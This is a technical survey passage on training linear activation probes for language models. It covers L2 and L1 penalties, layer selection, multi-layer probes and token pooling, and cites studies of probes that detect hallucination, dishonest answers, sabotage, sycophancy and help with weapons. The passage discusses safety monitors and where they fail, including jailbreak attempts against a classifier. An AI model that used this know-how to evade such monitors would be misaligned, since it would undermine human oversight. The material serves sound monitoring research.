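Different optimizers then lead to different probe directions. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that plain gradient descent tends towards the separator with the widest margin, but very slowly. The remaining difference in direction shrinks roughly as 1/log t after t steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Probing the Probes* that Adam, which gives each weight its own step size, leads to markedly different weights. They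 probed ResNet-50 for 148 kinds of object, using 50 images with the object and 50 without it. Logistic regression separated the training images perfectly for all 148 objects, but it classified only 81% of new images correctly on average, where guessing gives 50%.

Text datasets behave similarly. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six of them at 28 layers each and found a perfect linear separator for the training set in 152 of 168 cases. Some runs of their solver did not converge, so the true number may be higher. On the hate-speech dataset HateXplain, 26 of the 28 layers were separable, but even at its best layer, no probe in the study classified more than 79% of new posts correctly.

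Training accuracy is also a poor guide to which features a probe uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), a logistic probe that classified statements as true or false kept a training accuracy between 0.980 and 1.000 at every penalty tried, from a fairly strong one to none. The features with the largest weights changed with the penalty, so identifying the features such a probe relies on requires an arbitrary choice of penalty.

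### What an L2 penalty does to the weights

The usual remedy is an L2 penalty, also called ridge regularization. Training then minimizes

average cross-entropy + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lengthening the weights now costs more than it saves beyond some point, so a finite minimum exists. It is also unique, which leaves no random seeds to choose among. At the minimum, the pull of the examples balances that of the penalty:

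λw = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − σ(sᵢ)) xᵢ

Here n is the number of examples, and yᵢ, sᵢ and xᵢ are the label, score and activation of example i. The weights are therefore a sum of the training activations, each weighted in proportion to the error on that example.

If λ is very large, w shrinks towards zero and the activations hardly affect the scores. With balanced classes, every predicted probability is then close to one half. Positive examples have an error of about ½ and negative ones of about −½, so

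λw ≈ (1/n)(½ · (n/2) · μ₊ − ½ · (n/2) · μ₋) = ¼(μ₊ − μ₋)

As the L2 penalty grows, the direction found by logistic regression thus approaches the difference of means. If the constant b is not penalized, this also holds for unbalanced classes, because b adjusts to the share of positives and only the factor ¼ changes. As the penalty λ approaches zero on separable data, the direction approaches that of the separator with the widest margin.

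The earlier example of four statements, in which a large irrelevant feature overlaps with truth, shows the whole range. Solving the equation for several values of λ gives:

| Penalty λ | Direction of w | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Towards infinity | (1.00, 0.00) | 50% |
| 10 | (1.00, −0.09) | 50% |
| 1 | (0.92, −0.40) | 100% |
| 0.1 | (0.83, −0.56) | 100% |
| Towards zero | (0.80, −0.60) | 100% |

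In this example, a weaker penalty can only help, because the four noiseless points represent the two features exactly. With real activations, a weak penalty also lets the probe use accidental differences between the training examples, so the best λ is usually an intermediate value.

Early stopping, which Alain and Bengio used on MNIST, has a similar effect. If the weights start at zero, stopping after t steps of size η acts roughly like a penalty of strength 1/(ηt).

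Papers seldom report λ. The scikit-learn library instead uses C, which weights the sum of the training losses against the penalty, so that λ = 1/(Cn). With the default, C = 1, the penalty therefore weakens relative to the average loss as the dataset grows. Misjudging the scale can greatly reduce a probe's accuracy. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which used 64,000 training examples and 11 classes, setting C to 1/n lowered accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418.

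### Rescaling and reducing the activations

The effect of an L2 penalty depends on the scale of each coordinate. A coordinate that varies widely can change the score a lot with a small weight, so the penalty barely restrains it. Standardizing removes this difference in scale by subtracting each coordinate's training mean and dividing by its standard deviation. After training, dividing each weight by the same standard deviation converts the weights back to the scale of the original activations.

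Standardizing also changes the direction a probe approaches as the penalty grows very strong. In standardized units, this direction has components Δⱼ/sⱼ, where Δⱼ is the difference between the class means in coordinate j and sⱼ is that coordinate's standard deviation. In the original units, the components are Δⱼ/sⱼ². This resembles the whitened direction, but it corrects only for each coordinate's variance and ignores the covariances between coordinates.

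Full whitening can greatly reduce a probe's performance when data are limited. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual answers from fabricated ones, using three datasets and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On held-out examples from the same datasets, L2-penalized logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952, but whitening the activations first lowered this to 0.790. With thousands of dimensions, many directions have very little variance, and much of that variance is noise. Whitening scales these directions up to vary as much as the informative ones, so the penalty treats both kinds alike.

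Shrinkage offers a compromise. It replaces the estimated covariance with

(1 − α)Σ + αvI

where v is the average variance of the coordinates, I is the identity matrix, and α lies between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives the difference of means, and setting it to 0 gives full whitening. In the same experiment, the difference of means scored 0.834 and a shrinkage version of linear discriminant analysis scored 0.920, which removes about half of the remaining error. The logistic probe was still better.

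Another option is to reduce the number of dimensions before fitting the probe. Principal component analysis keeps the directions along which activations vary most, whether or not they relate to the label. Partial least squares finds directions along which activations vary with the label, and with two classes its first component is the difference of means. When Lee and colleagues had at most 200 training examples, three components from partial least squares worked better than logistic regression on all dimensions. With 500 or more, logistic regression on all dimensions was better, presumably because there was enough data to use the information that the three components discard.

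### How much the penalty strength matters

Cross-validation chooses the regularization strength using only the training data. It splits the examples into, for example, five parts, trains a probe on four of them with each candidate strength, and scores it on the fifth. This repeats until each part has been held out once. The strength with the best average score is then used to train a final probe on all the examples. Related examples, such as several statements about the same person, should stay in the same part. Otherwise a probe can score well by memorizing details that recur in training and validation, and the procedure favours too weak a penalty.

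Gao and colleagues measured what tuning adds. They compared logistic regression at a fixed λ of 1/n, which is the scikit-learn default, with a version that chose λ on a validation set. They standardized the activations for both and used six language models. Averaging over the models gives these accuracies at the best layer, alongside the difference of means with a midpoint threshold:

| Dataset | Difference of means | Logistic, fixed penalty | Logistic, tuned penalty |
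|---|---|---|---|
| STSA (sentiment) | 91% | 93% | 94% |
| Cities | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Common | 70% | 67% | 73% |
| CounterFact | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| HateXplain | 70% | 70% | 76% |
| Sarcasm | 87% | 92% | 93% |

Tuning raised the overall average from 83.6% to 86.6%, which cut the error by 19%. Almost all of this gain came from the three hardest datasets, where a probe that fits the training labels closely learns the most noise. On Common, the default logistic probe did worse than the difference of means for all six models. Using the default setting can therefore make logistic regression look no better than the difference of means, or make a more elaborate probe look much better than logistic regression.

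Hallucination detection improved by a similar amount. Lee and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of their models and strengthened the penalty from C = 1 to C = 0.001. The average AUROC at the best layer rose from 0.935 to 0.957, closing 34% of the gap to a perfect score, and a probe on the last layer improved from 0.889 to 0.921. They had found C = 0.001 best in a sweep on one model and the same three datasets, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The benefit over no penalty is less clear, because they report the unpenalized probe's average score as both 0.928 and 0.950, compared with 0.952 with the penalty.

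Changing the penalty's strength made little difference in an experiment on TabPFNv2, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) refitted probes at every layer for 45 datasets with C between 0.01 and 100. At each layer, the average accuracy at C = 1 was within 0.012 of the averages at 0.1 and 10. Accuracy rose by 0.29 to 0.32 between the eighth and ninth layers at every setting. A reasonable fixed penalty may therefore be enough for comparing layers, which was Alain and Bengio's aim.

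*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that its results are robust to the penalty, but on weaker evidence. The study chose C from four values by cross-validation and inferred robustness from AUROC scores of at least 0.998, without comparing the values directly. Scores that close to the maximum leave almost no room for differences between values of C. The smallest value it considered, 0.01, was ten times the best value in the hallucination experiment.

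Tuning also makes the direction more reproducible. Gao and colleagues refitted each probe 20 times, leaving out a random 20% of the examples each time. The median cosine between the resulting directions, averaged over layers, was 0.90 with tuning and 0.81 with the fixed penalty, while the difference of means remained more stable than either. Their theoretical model, which assumes Gaussian activations, explains why the penalty affects both accuracy and stability. It divides w into a part of length a along the true direction and a part of length r at right angles to it, which comes from noise. Two probes trained on independent samples share only the first part, so their cosine is about

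a² / (a² + r²)

If the two parts are equally long, the cosine is 0.5. Reducing r relative to a makes the direction more stable and brings it closer to the true one, which improves classification.

Both of these direct tests on language models used test examples from the same datasets as the training examples, so they do not show which penalty works best on unfamiliar data. A stronger penalty might work better there, because it moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, and in Bajwa and Poesio's experiment logistic regression lost most of its lead over that estimator when the test data changed. This remains a conjecture until someone varies the penalty in an out-of-distribution test. Any benefit may be small, since the difference of means can also fail on unfamiliar data. When Lee and colleagues computed it from prepared answers, it scored up to 0.943 on similar answers but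 only 0.477, no better than chance, on text that the model had written itself.

### Sparse probes

An L1 penalty replaces ‖w‖² with the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The L2 penalty pulls each weight toward zero in proportion to its size, so the pull fades as the weight shrinks. The L1 penalty pulls equally hard at any size, so it sets many weights to exactly zero. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that each penalty corresponds to assuming that the weights follow a particular distribution before we see any data. For L2 the distribution is normal, and for L1 it is Laplace, which has a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails. They used neither penalty because nobody knows how the weights of true concept directions are distributed.

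A sparse probe can also have a hard limit on the number of coordinates it uses. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues used probes limited to k neurons to look for the neurons that represent a feature. Such a probe is somewhat less accurate, but it produces a short list of neurons that a researcher can inspect.

Lee and colleagues later measured this cost for hallucinations. They ranked the coordinates of each activation with an L1 probe and then trained an L2 probe on the highest-ranked ones:

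| Coordinates available to the probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All 3,584 to 4,096, without a penalty | 0.950 |
| About 800, selected by the L1 probe itself | 0.942 |
| Best 200 | 0.933 |
| Best 100 | 0.919 |
| Best 50 | 0.896 |
| Random 100 | 0.840 |

Limiting the probe to 200 coordinates increased the remaining error by about a third, and limiting it to 50 doubled the error. Even 100 random coordinates did about as well as the difference of means over all coordinates, so the information must be spread widely through the activation. The selection was also unstable, with only four of the 20 highest-ranked coordinates appearing in all five folds of the cross-validation. When several coordinates carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and a small change in the data can change which one it keeps. A sparse probe may therefore be an adequate detector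 without identifying any special set of neurons.

L1 penalties are also common for probes that use derived features. For example, the L1-penalized probe in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses measures of how widely each attention head spreads its attention. Weakening the penalty beyond a setting of 0.1 did not further improve the probe's performance.

### Training on a handful of positive examples

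A safety monitor may have to detect behaviour that developers have seen only a few times, although they have many examples of ordinary behaviour. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the surplus of ordinary, or negative, examples helps. They compared balanced training, with as many negatives as positives, with imbalanced training, which used all the available negatives. One task was to detect spam emails, using Gemma-2-9b and 1,750 negatives. The other was to detect dishonest answers that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave under pressure, using 340 negatives and only cases in which the model evidently knew the right answer. The test sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives.

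The main results use untuned probes, because someone with three positive examples can't spare any for validation. The linear probes used an L2 penalty with C = 1 and gave the two classes equal total weight, so with three positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive counts about 583 times as much as each negative. Without this weighting, a probe could achieve a low loss by giving every example a low score.

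Averaged over the five best types of probe, the change from balanced to imbalanced training was:

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |

The AUROC benefit nearly disappeared with 50 to 150 positive examples, but recall (the share of positive examples that the probe detects) still improved on the honesty task by about as much as before.

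A calculation for the difference of means shows why extra negatives should help less as positives become more plentiful. If activations vary within each class with variance v in some direction, the estimated difference has a variance of v(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. With three positives, raising the negatives from three to 1,750 lowers this variance from 0.67v to 0.33v. With 100 positives, raising the negatives from 100 to 1,750 lowers it from 0.020v to 0.011v. The variance roughly halves in both cases, but with 100 positives it was already small. Extra negatives cannot reduce it by more than half from a balanced start, because the error in the mean of the positives remains. A trained probe can benefit further, since it can also learn from the negatives which variation is irrelevant.

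However, attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, often did better with balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that the many negative examples in unbalanced data overwhelmed these probes. They applied class weights only to the linear probes and to probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that re-expresses an activation as a long list of mostly zero values). The lack of class weights may therefore explain part of the difference.

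Tyagi and Heimersheim also added synthetic spam to the positives. They showed GPT-4o-mini between one and ten real emails and asked for new ones, rejecting exact duplicates. For the five best types of probe, doubling the number of positives this way worked best. It raised AUROC by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, which was about as good as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 types, tripling the number worked best. Expanding the set 10 or 20 times generally made the probes worse, particularly when there were very few real emails to begin with. Many generated emails resembled one another, so a probe could learn the generator's style along with the signs of spam. Probes based on class averages declined most, while those on sparse-autoencoder features kept improving.

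The experiment also tested values of C from 0.001 to 10,000 for the linear probes and compared them with C chosen by cross-validation. The validation positives came from a separate pool and are not counted in the reported training sizes. Those results show what a well-chosen penalty could achieve, but a developer with only three positive examples could not reproduce the procedure. Choosing C on a related task with more labels might be a practical substitute if the same value suits both tasks.

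The advantage of extra negatives did not carry over reliably to text-message spam. There, imbalanced training with 1 to 10 positive emails raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, it lowered AUROC by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. A probe trained on thousands of negatives from one email collection can learn what is normal in that collection, which is of little use for text messages.

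Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how much a probe can rely on such context. For each object, they trained a second probe whose only positive examples were images that did not contain the object but that the first probe had wrongly classified as positive. The second probe still classified 74% of the original test images correctly, compared with 81% for the first. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Neither probe used a penalty, but a penalty would not necessarily have removed the problem. It favours small weights, and a background feature can separate the training images with weights just as small as those for the object. Negative examples that share the background but lack the object address the problem more directly.

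## Choosing a layer and combining several

Besides the penalty and the training data, researchers must choose which layer the probe reads. Alain and Bengio tested every layer and found that the error fell almost steadily towards the output, so the last layer was a safe choice for their networks. It often isn't in language models, so researchers have developed rules for picking a better layer and probes that read several layers at once.

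### Why accuracy need not rise with depth

ResNet-50 ends in a linear softmax classifier, and Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same categories. Training therefore pushed the last activations towards being linearly separable by category, which is what the probes measured.

A language model also ends in a linear classifier, but its classes are the tokens of its vocabulary. It computes a score for every possible next token from the final activation and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The city of Paris is in Spain.", the next token probably starts a new sentence, and the statement's falsehood has little effect on which token that is. The last layers have to help predict the next token, not separate true statements from false ones. An earlier layer may have computed whether the statement is true, but later layers add much unrelated variation.

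In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) also argue that the final layer may be best for a network trained on a single task, but not necessarily for a model trained to serve many. In their tests on image models, probe accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer when the task's images differed greatly from the pretraining data. After they fine-tuned a model on the task, accuracy rose steadily towards the last layers, as it had in 2016.

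They also probed nine language models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 24 text classification tasks, averaging the activations over tokens. Reading the residual stream 60% of the way through the model instead of at the end raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points in eight of the models and lowered it by 1.1 points in the ninth, the smallest Llama model. The average gain was about half a point.

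Changing where within a layer the probe reads produced a larger gain. Before a layer's feedforward network processes the residual stream, a normalization step rescales each token's activation to a standard size. Probing the output of this step at 60% depth improved on probing the final residual stream by 2.0 to 3.5 points, or 2.4 on average. One plausible reason is that activations are averaged over tokens, and without normalization a few tokens with very large activations can dominate the mean. Odonnat and colleagues chose this location after seeing the test scores, so the gain is probably somewhat smaller on new tasks.

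### Selecting a layer on held-out data

The simplest way to choose a layer is to tune it like the penalty strength. Cross-validation scores a probe at every layer, and the final probe uses the layer with the best average score. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026), which probes for whether a document is relevant to a query, uses one validation set to choose both the layer and the penalty strength. It separately reports an "oracle" result for the layer that scored best on the test data.

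The two numbers differ because the best of many noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Suppose 32 layers all have a true accuracy of 90% and we test each on 500 examples, so that each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If errors were independent across layers, the highest score would exceed 90% by about two standard errors, or nearly three points. Neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the real bias is smaller.

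*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divided its data into three parts and scored 12 layers per model. For each part, it chose the layer that did best on the other two and tested that layer on the remaining part. Reporting the peak layer's accuracy instead would have overstated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. That is small next to an accuracy of 0.70, but many refinements to probes improve accuracy by no more than 0.01 or 0.02.

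A layer chosen by cross-validation on one kind of data can still transfer poorly to another. Several layers often score almost equally well, and those scores don't show which of them will transfer well.

### The Earliest Informative Layer rule

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, proposed a rule for this situation. They wanted probes that extract a model's knowledge even when its answers are wrong, so they fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to make systematic errors. The models learned to answer correctly when the name in the prompt was Alice and to follow a false rule when it was Bob. In the addition task, for instance, the false rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

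A probe trained on Alice's questions can learn a direction for the correct answer or a direction for the answer the model is about to give. These answers are the same in every training example, so neither the labels nor a validation score on more of Alice's questions can show which direction the probe learned. The answers differ on Bob's questions. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer there, while probes in later layers sometimes predicted the model's output instead. Among probes trained with labels, a high score on Alice's questions was a poor guide to the score on Bob's.

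The Earliest Informative Layer rule therefore prefers an early layer, provided that it does nearly as well as the best one on familiar data. A layer l counts as informative if

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (AUROC of the best layer − 0.5)

and the rule picks the first such layer. If there is none, which happens only when no layer beats chance, it falls back on the middle of the network.

Here is how it works on invented validation scores for a model with eight layers:

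| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The best AUROC is 0.95, which is 0.45 above chance. A layer must reach 95% of that margin, or 0.4275 above chance, so it needs an AUROC of at least 0.9275. Layer 4 is the first to reach this threshold, whereas ordinary cross-validation would choose layer 7. Without subtracting chance, the threshold would be 95% of 0.95, or 0.9025, and layer 3 would also qualify.

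The rule gives up some accuracy on familiar data for a better chance of transfer. Moving from layer 7 to layer 4 lowers AUROC by only 0.02, but increases the remaining error from 0.05 to 0.07. If the best layer had a perfect AUROC, any layer with an AUROC above 0.975 would qualify under the rule.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Their lower reference point was a probe trained to predict Bob's false labels, which reached an AUROC of 0.53 against the truth, and their upper one was a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts, which reached 0.87. Logistic regression at the selected layers recovered 68% of the gap between them. The best method recovered 75%. It gave logistic regression two activations per question, one after appending the answer "true" and one after appending "false". The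 main comparison evaluates every method at the layer the rule selects, so it does not measure how much the rule contributes.

Odonnat and colleagues found a similar advantage for earlier layers in image models. They trained probes on clean photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and tested them on copies degraded by noise, snow or motion blur. The best layer to probe was earlier when the degradation was more severe.

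### Factual statements and reasoning

The best layer to probe also depends on what the model has to compute. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a logistic probe for truth at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used the activations at the full stop ending each statement and varied the number of steps needed to judge the statement. The factual statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to claims about how many cities in a list belong to a given country. The arithmetic statements, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, had one to three operations.

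In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, probes for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts became almost perfect in early to middle layers. Probes for arithmetic and for counting over five or six cities became accurate only in much later layers. Counting over two cities behaved like simple fact retrieval. According to Poulis and colleagues, this is because a model can check "exactly two of these two cities are in France" as two separate facts, without keeping a count.

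Some earlier studies chose a single layer by comparing the variance between the true and false classes with the variance within them. Poulis and colleagues found that this ratio peaked at different layers for different tasks. A layer chosen using factual statements can therefore be too early for arithmetic, where the model may not yet have finished computing the result.

They also found a case in which probing an early layer gives misleading results. Probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but from layer 4 to layer 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC close to 0. The same kind of probe classified negations correctly only in the middle layers.

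To explain the inversion, Poulis and colleagues compared two directions. A general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, and a second direction changes sign when a "not" appears. At layer 7, the second direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, while the general direction explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and by the middle of the network the general direction dominated. A probe on an early layer may simply detect the association between Paris and France. Marks and Tegmark added negated statements to cancel out that association.

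On these data, the Earliest Informative Layer rule would stop at about layer 4 and choose an inverted probe. The rule was meant to avoid late layers that follow the model's output, and in the original experiments early layers carried little signal of any kind. That assumption fails for simple facts, because a superficial feature predicts the label almost perfectly near the start of the network. Selecting the layer with a different kind of validation data, such as negated statements, would have exposed the problem. This requires some idea of how future data might differ, but it tests transfer directly instead of inferring it from depth.

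### Three ways to read several layers

A probe can also read several layers and avoid committing to one. Write x_1 to x_L for a token's activations at L layers, each with d numbers. Concatenation joins them into one long vector and fits a separate weight to every number:

score = w_1·x_1 + … + w_L·x_L + b

A learned weighted sum first mixes the layers into a single vector and then applies one direction to the mixture:

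score = w·(s_1x_1 + … + s_Lx_L) + b

The mixing weights s usually come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1. In 2018, Peters and colleagues used such a mixture for ELMo, an early language model that supplied text representations for other systems, and learned separate weights for each task. In 2019, Tenney and colleagues applied the idea to BERT, a later model. They used the learned weights to see at which depth BERT represented different kinds of linguistic information, which mattered more to them than building the best detector.

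The remaining method trains an independent probe at each layer and averages their outputs. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its detectors of sabotage, following a 2026 method by Taufeeque and colleagues. It leaves out any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more. With balanced classes, a probe that always outputs 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so this cut-off removes layers whose probes have learned little.

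For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers, the methods have the following numbers of adjustable parameters:

| Probe | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single layer | d + 1 | 4,097 |
| Learned weighted sum | d + L + 1 | 4,129 |
| Concatenation | Ld + 1 | 131,073 |
| Average of one probe per layer | L(d + 1) | 131,104 |

If we average raw scores rather than probabilities, all of these probes are linear functions of the concatenated activations. A probe on the concatenation can therefore reproduce any of the others in principle, although the methods differ in which of these functions training can find.

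A weighted sum applies the same direction w at every layer, which works only if the model represents the property roughly the same way throughout. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple facts point in similar directions across the late layers but in different directions across the early ones, so mixing early and late layers would weaken the signal. The weighted sum also multiplies two sets of learned parameters, s and w, so training is no longer a convex problem, as it was in the 2016 method. Concatenating the layers or training each layer's probe separately keeps the problem convex.

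Only a probe trained on concatenated layers can learn to use one layer to correct another. Suppose one coordinate of the residual stream is 3 or −3 at layer 8, regardless of whether the statement is true. By layer 12, the model has added 1 to it for true statements and −1 for false ones. True statements then have values of 4 and −2 and false ones 2 and −4, so layer 12 alone gives an AUROC of 0.75. Subtracting the layer 8 value from the layer 12 value leaves 1 or −1, which separates the classes perfectly. An average of independent probes cannot reproduce this subtraction because the layer 8 probe has no signal to learn from, and a mixture with positive weights cannot subtract one layer from another.

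Averaging has a different advantage. If each layer's score contains noise with variance v, and the noise in any two layers has a correlation of ρ, the average of L scores has a noise variance of

v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/L)

Averaging over 32 layers removes about two thirds of the noise variance if the noise in different layers has a correlation of 0.3, but only 19% if the correlation is 0.8. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so their noise is probably highly correlated. Reading a few layers spread over the network can therefore give most of the benefit of reading all of them.

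Mallen and colleagues also combined layers without averaging. For each question, they listed the scores from every layer's probe and measured how unusual this list was compared with the lists for Alice's easy questions. With logistic probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.94, although they gave the detector no examples of Bob's questions in advance. Averaging would have discarded differences between the layers' scores that may help identify Bob's questions.

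### What the extra layers contribute

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, compared concatenation with single layers. Their probe predicts whether a language model needs an external tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, to complete a task. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed without one, trained on 900 tasks and tested on 2,250 others. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its answer. The AUROC scores were:

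| Model | All layers | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.894 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.948 | 0.916 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.957 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.952 | 0.921 | 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.927 | 0.894 | 0.880 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.912 | 0.908 |

Probes that read all layers scored 0.024 to 0.033 higher than the better of the two single-layer probes, which removes 23% to 39% of the remaining error. The gain held for every model, even though the largest model's probe had 663,552 weights and only 900 training examples. A strong L2 penalty evidently controlled the overfitting.

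However, the middle and last layers are arbitrary choices, and another layer may be considerably better. In Lee and colleagues' hallucination experiment, using the best layer instead of the last removed 46% of the remaining error, more than concatenation removed here. The tasks differ, so concatenation might still beat the best single layer, but the gain could be much smaller.

The penalty may also have favoured concatenation. If L layers contain copies of the same activation, a concatenated probe can spread a direction w over them, giving each copy a weight vector of w/L. The score stays the same, but the sum of the squared weights falls from ‖w‖² to ‖w‖²/L. A penalty of strength λ on the concatenated probe therefore has the same effect as a penalty of λ/L on a probe trained on a single copy, so concatenation can change the result even when the extra layers add no information.

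Sun and colleagues may well have over-regularized their single-layer probes. Their default penalty of λ = 10,000 (C = 0.0001 in scikit-learn) was close to the best value in their tests on concatenated layers, but they do not report a separate search for single layers. If the 41 layers read from Qwen3-14B were identical, applying the default to one of them would be like applying a penalty of 410,000 to all of them concatenated. Real layers differ, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. But raising the penalty on the concatenated probe from 10,000 to only 100,000 lowered its AUROC from 0.957 to 0.947 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.927 to 0.905 for Llama-3.1-8B.

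Anthropic researchers found a benefit from extra layers under more realistic conditions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a probe that monitors Claude Sonnet 4 for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get around the model's safeguards, excluding anyone whose attempts were in the training data. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. A probe that read all layers concatenated, trained with a loss designed for text that arrives token by token, had the lowest attack success rate, at about 1.4%. The rate counts harmful answers that the probe never flagged. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

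This is stronger evidence of practical value than a gain in AUROC, because it was measured at a strict threshold and against attackers absent from the probe's training data. It does not show why adding layers helps, because each added layer brings new activations but also more weights, more averaging of noise and a better chance of including a good layer.

The additional computation and delay are small. Cunningham and colleagues estimate 2Ld additional arithmetic operations per token, or about 262,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with roughly 16 billion for the model itself. Sun and colleagues measured a delay of less than 0.7 milliseconds per task for all six of their models.

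The way a concatenated probe divides its weights between layers would be a more direct sign of what each layer contributes. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) concatenated sparse-autoencoder features from various sets of layers to detect sycophancy. The weight on one layer-20 feature was 1.12 when the probe also used layer 13, 1.13 when it used four other layers and 1.11 when it used layers 22 and 24. If the layers had been interchangeable, a fully trained probe with an L2 penalty would have shared the weight among them. But after a short training run, the weight could be just as stable even if the layers carried the same information, because each weight's first update depends only on its own feature.

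Combining layers should add some new information, because the tool-use tasks mix arithmetic, factual recall and step-by-step execution. If the relevant signals appear at different depths, as Poulis and colleagues found for truth, no single layer is best for every task, and a probe that reads all the layers can use each one where it helps. The same would apply to a monitor for many kinds of harmful request.

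To find out, an experimenter would need to tune the penalty separately for each probe and compare the all-layer probe with two single-layer probes, one at the layer with the best validation score and one at the layer with the best test score. If the all-layer probe beats the first but only equals the second, its benefit is that nobody has to choose a layer. If it also beats the second, which has the unfair advantage of being picked using the test data, then combining layers works better than using any single layer. Averaging several probes trained on random subsets of the data at the best layer would then show how much of the gain comes from averaging the probes' errors and how much from the other layers.

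This test also needs unfamiliar data. Concatenation doesn't remove the problem that Mallen and Poulis and their colleagues encountered, because the probe's weights still come from the training set. If that set contains only affirmative facts, it has no examples that would lower the weights on the early layers that invert on negations. The same is true of the late layers that follow the model's output if the model always answers truthfully in training. A cut-off based on training loss would keep both groups of layers, since both classify the training examples well.

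## Pooling token activations into one score

Besides a choice of layer, a language-model probe needs a pooling rule to turn the activations from many tokens into one score. In Alain and Bengio's work, each photograph had one label and produced one activation per layer. A conversation of 1,000 tokens also has one label, such as harmful or harmless, but it produces 1,000 activations per layer.

The simplest rule is to read only the last token. Its activation can carry information from the entire text, but training rewards the model for carrying forward information that helps predict the next tokens, which may not include the property the probe is meant to detect. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes the context stored in a single activation as compressed and filtered, so pooling over many tokens can recover signals that no single position retains.

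### Six pooling rules

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six pooling rules. Write s_t = w·x_t + b for the score of token t in a text of N tokens. As an example, take a text of 1,000 tokens in which 10 tokens score 5 and the other 990, including the last, score −1. The rules give these results:

| Rule | Score of the text | Result in the example |
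|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_N | −1 |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_N)/N | −0.94 |
| Maximum | largest s_t | 5 |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest mean of T consecutive scores | 0.5 or −0.85 (T = 40) |
| Softmax-weighted | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t proportional to exp(s_t/φ) | −0.81 (φ = 5) or 3.8 (φ = 1) |
| Attention | Σ a_t s_t, with a_t proportional to exp(q·x_t) | 1.1 |

In the last two rows, the weights a_t add up to 1. The temperature φ is chosen in advance, and the probe learns the query vector q together with w.

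Because the probe is linear, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation. The mean of −0.94 is only 0.06 above the −1 of a text without any high-scoring tokens. A threshold between the two would work only if the average scores of ordinary texts differed by much less than that, and a change of topic or style could easily shift them by more.

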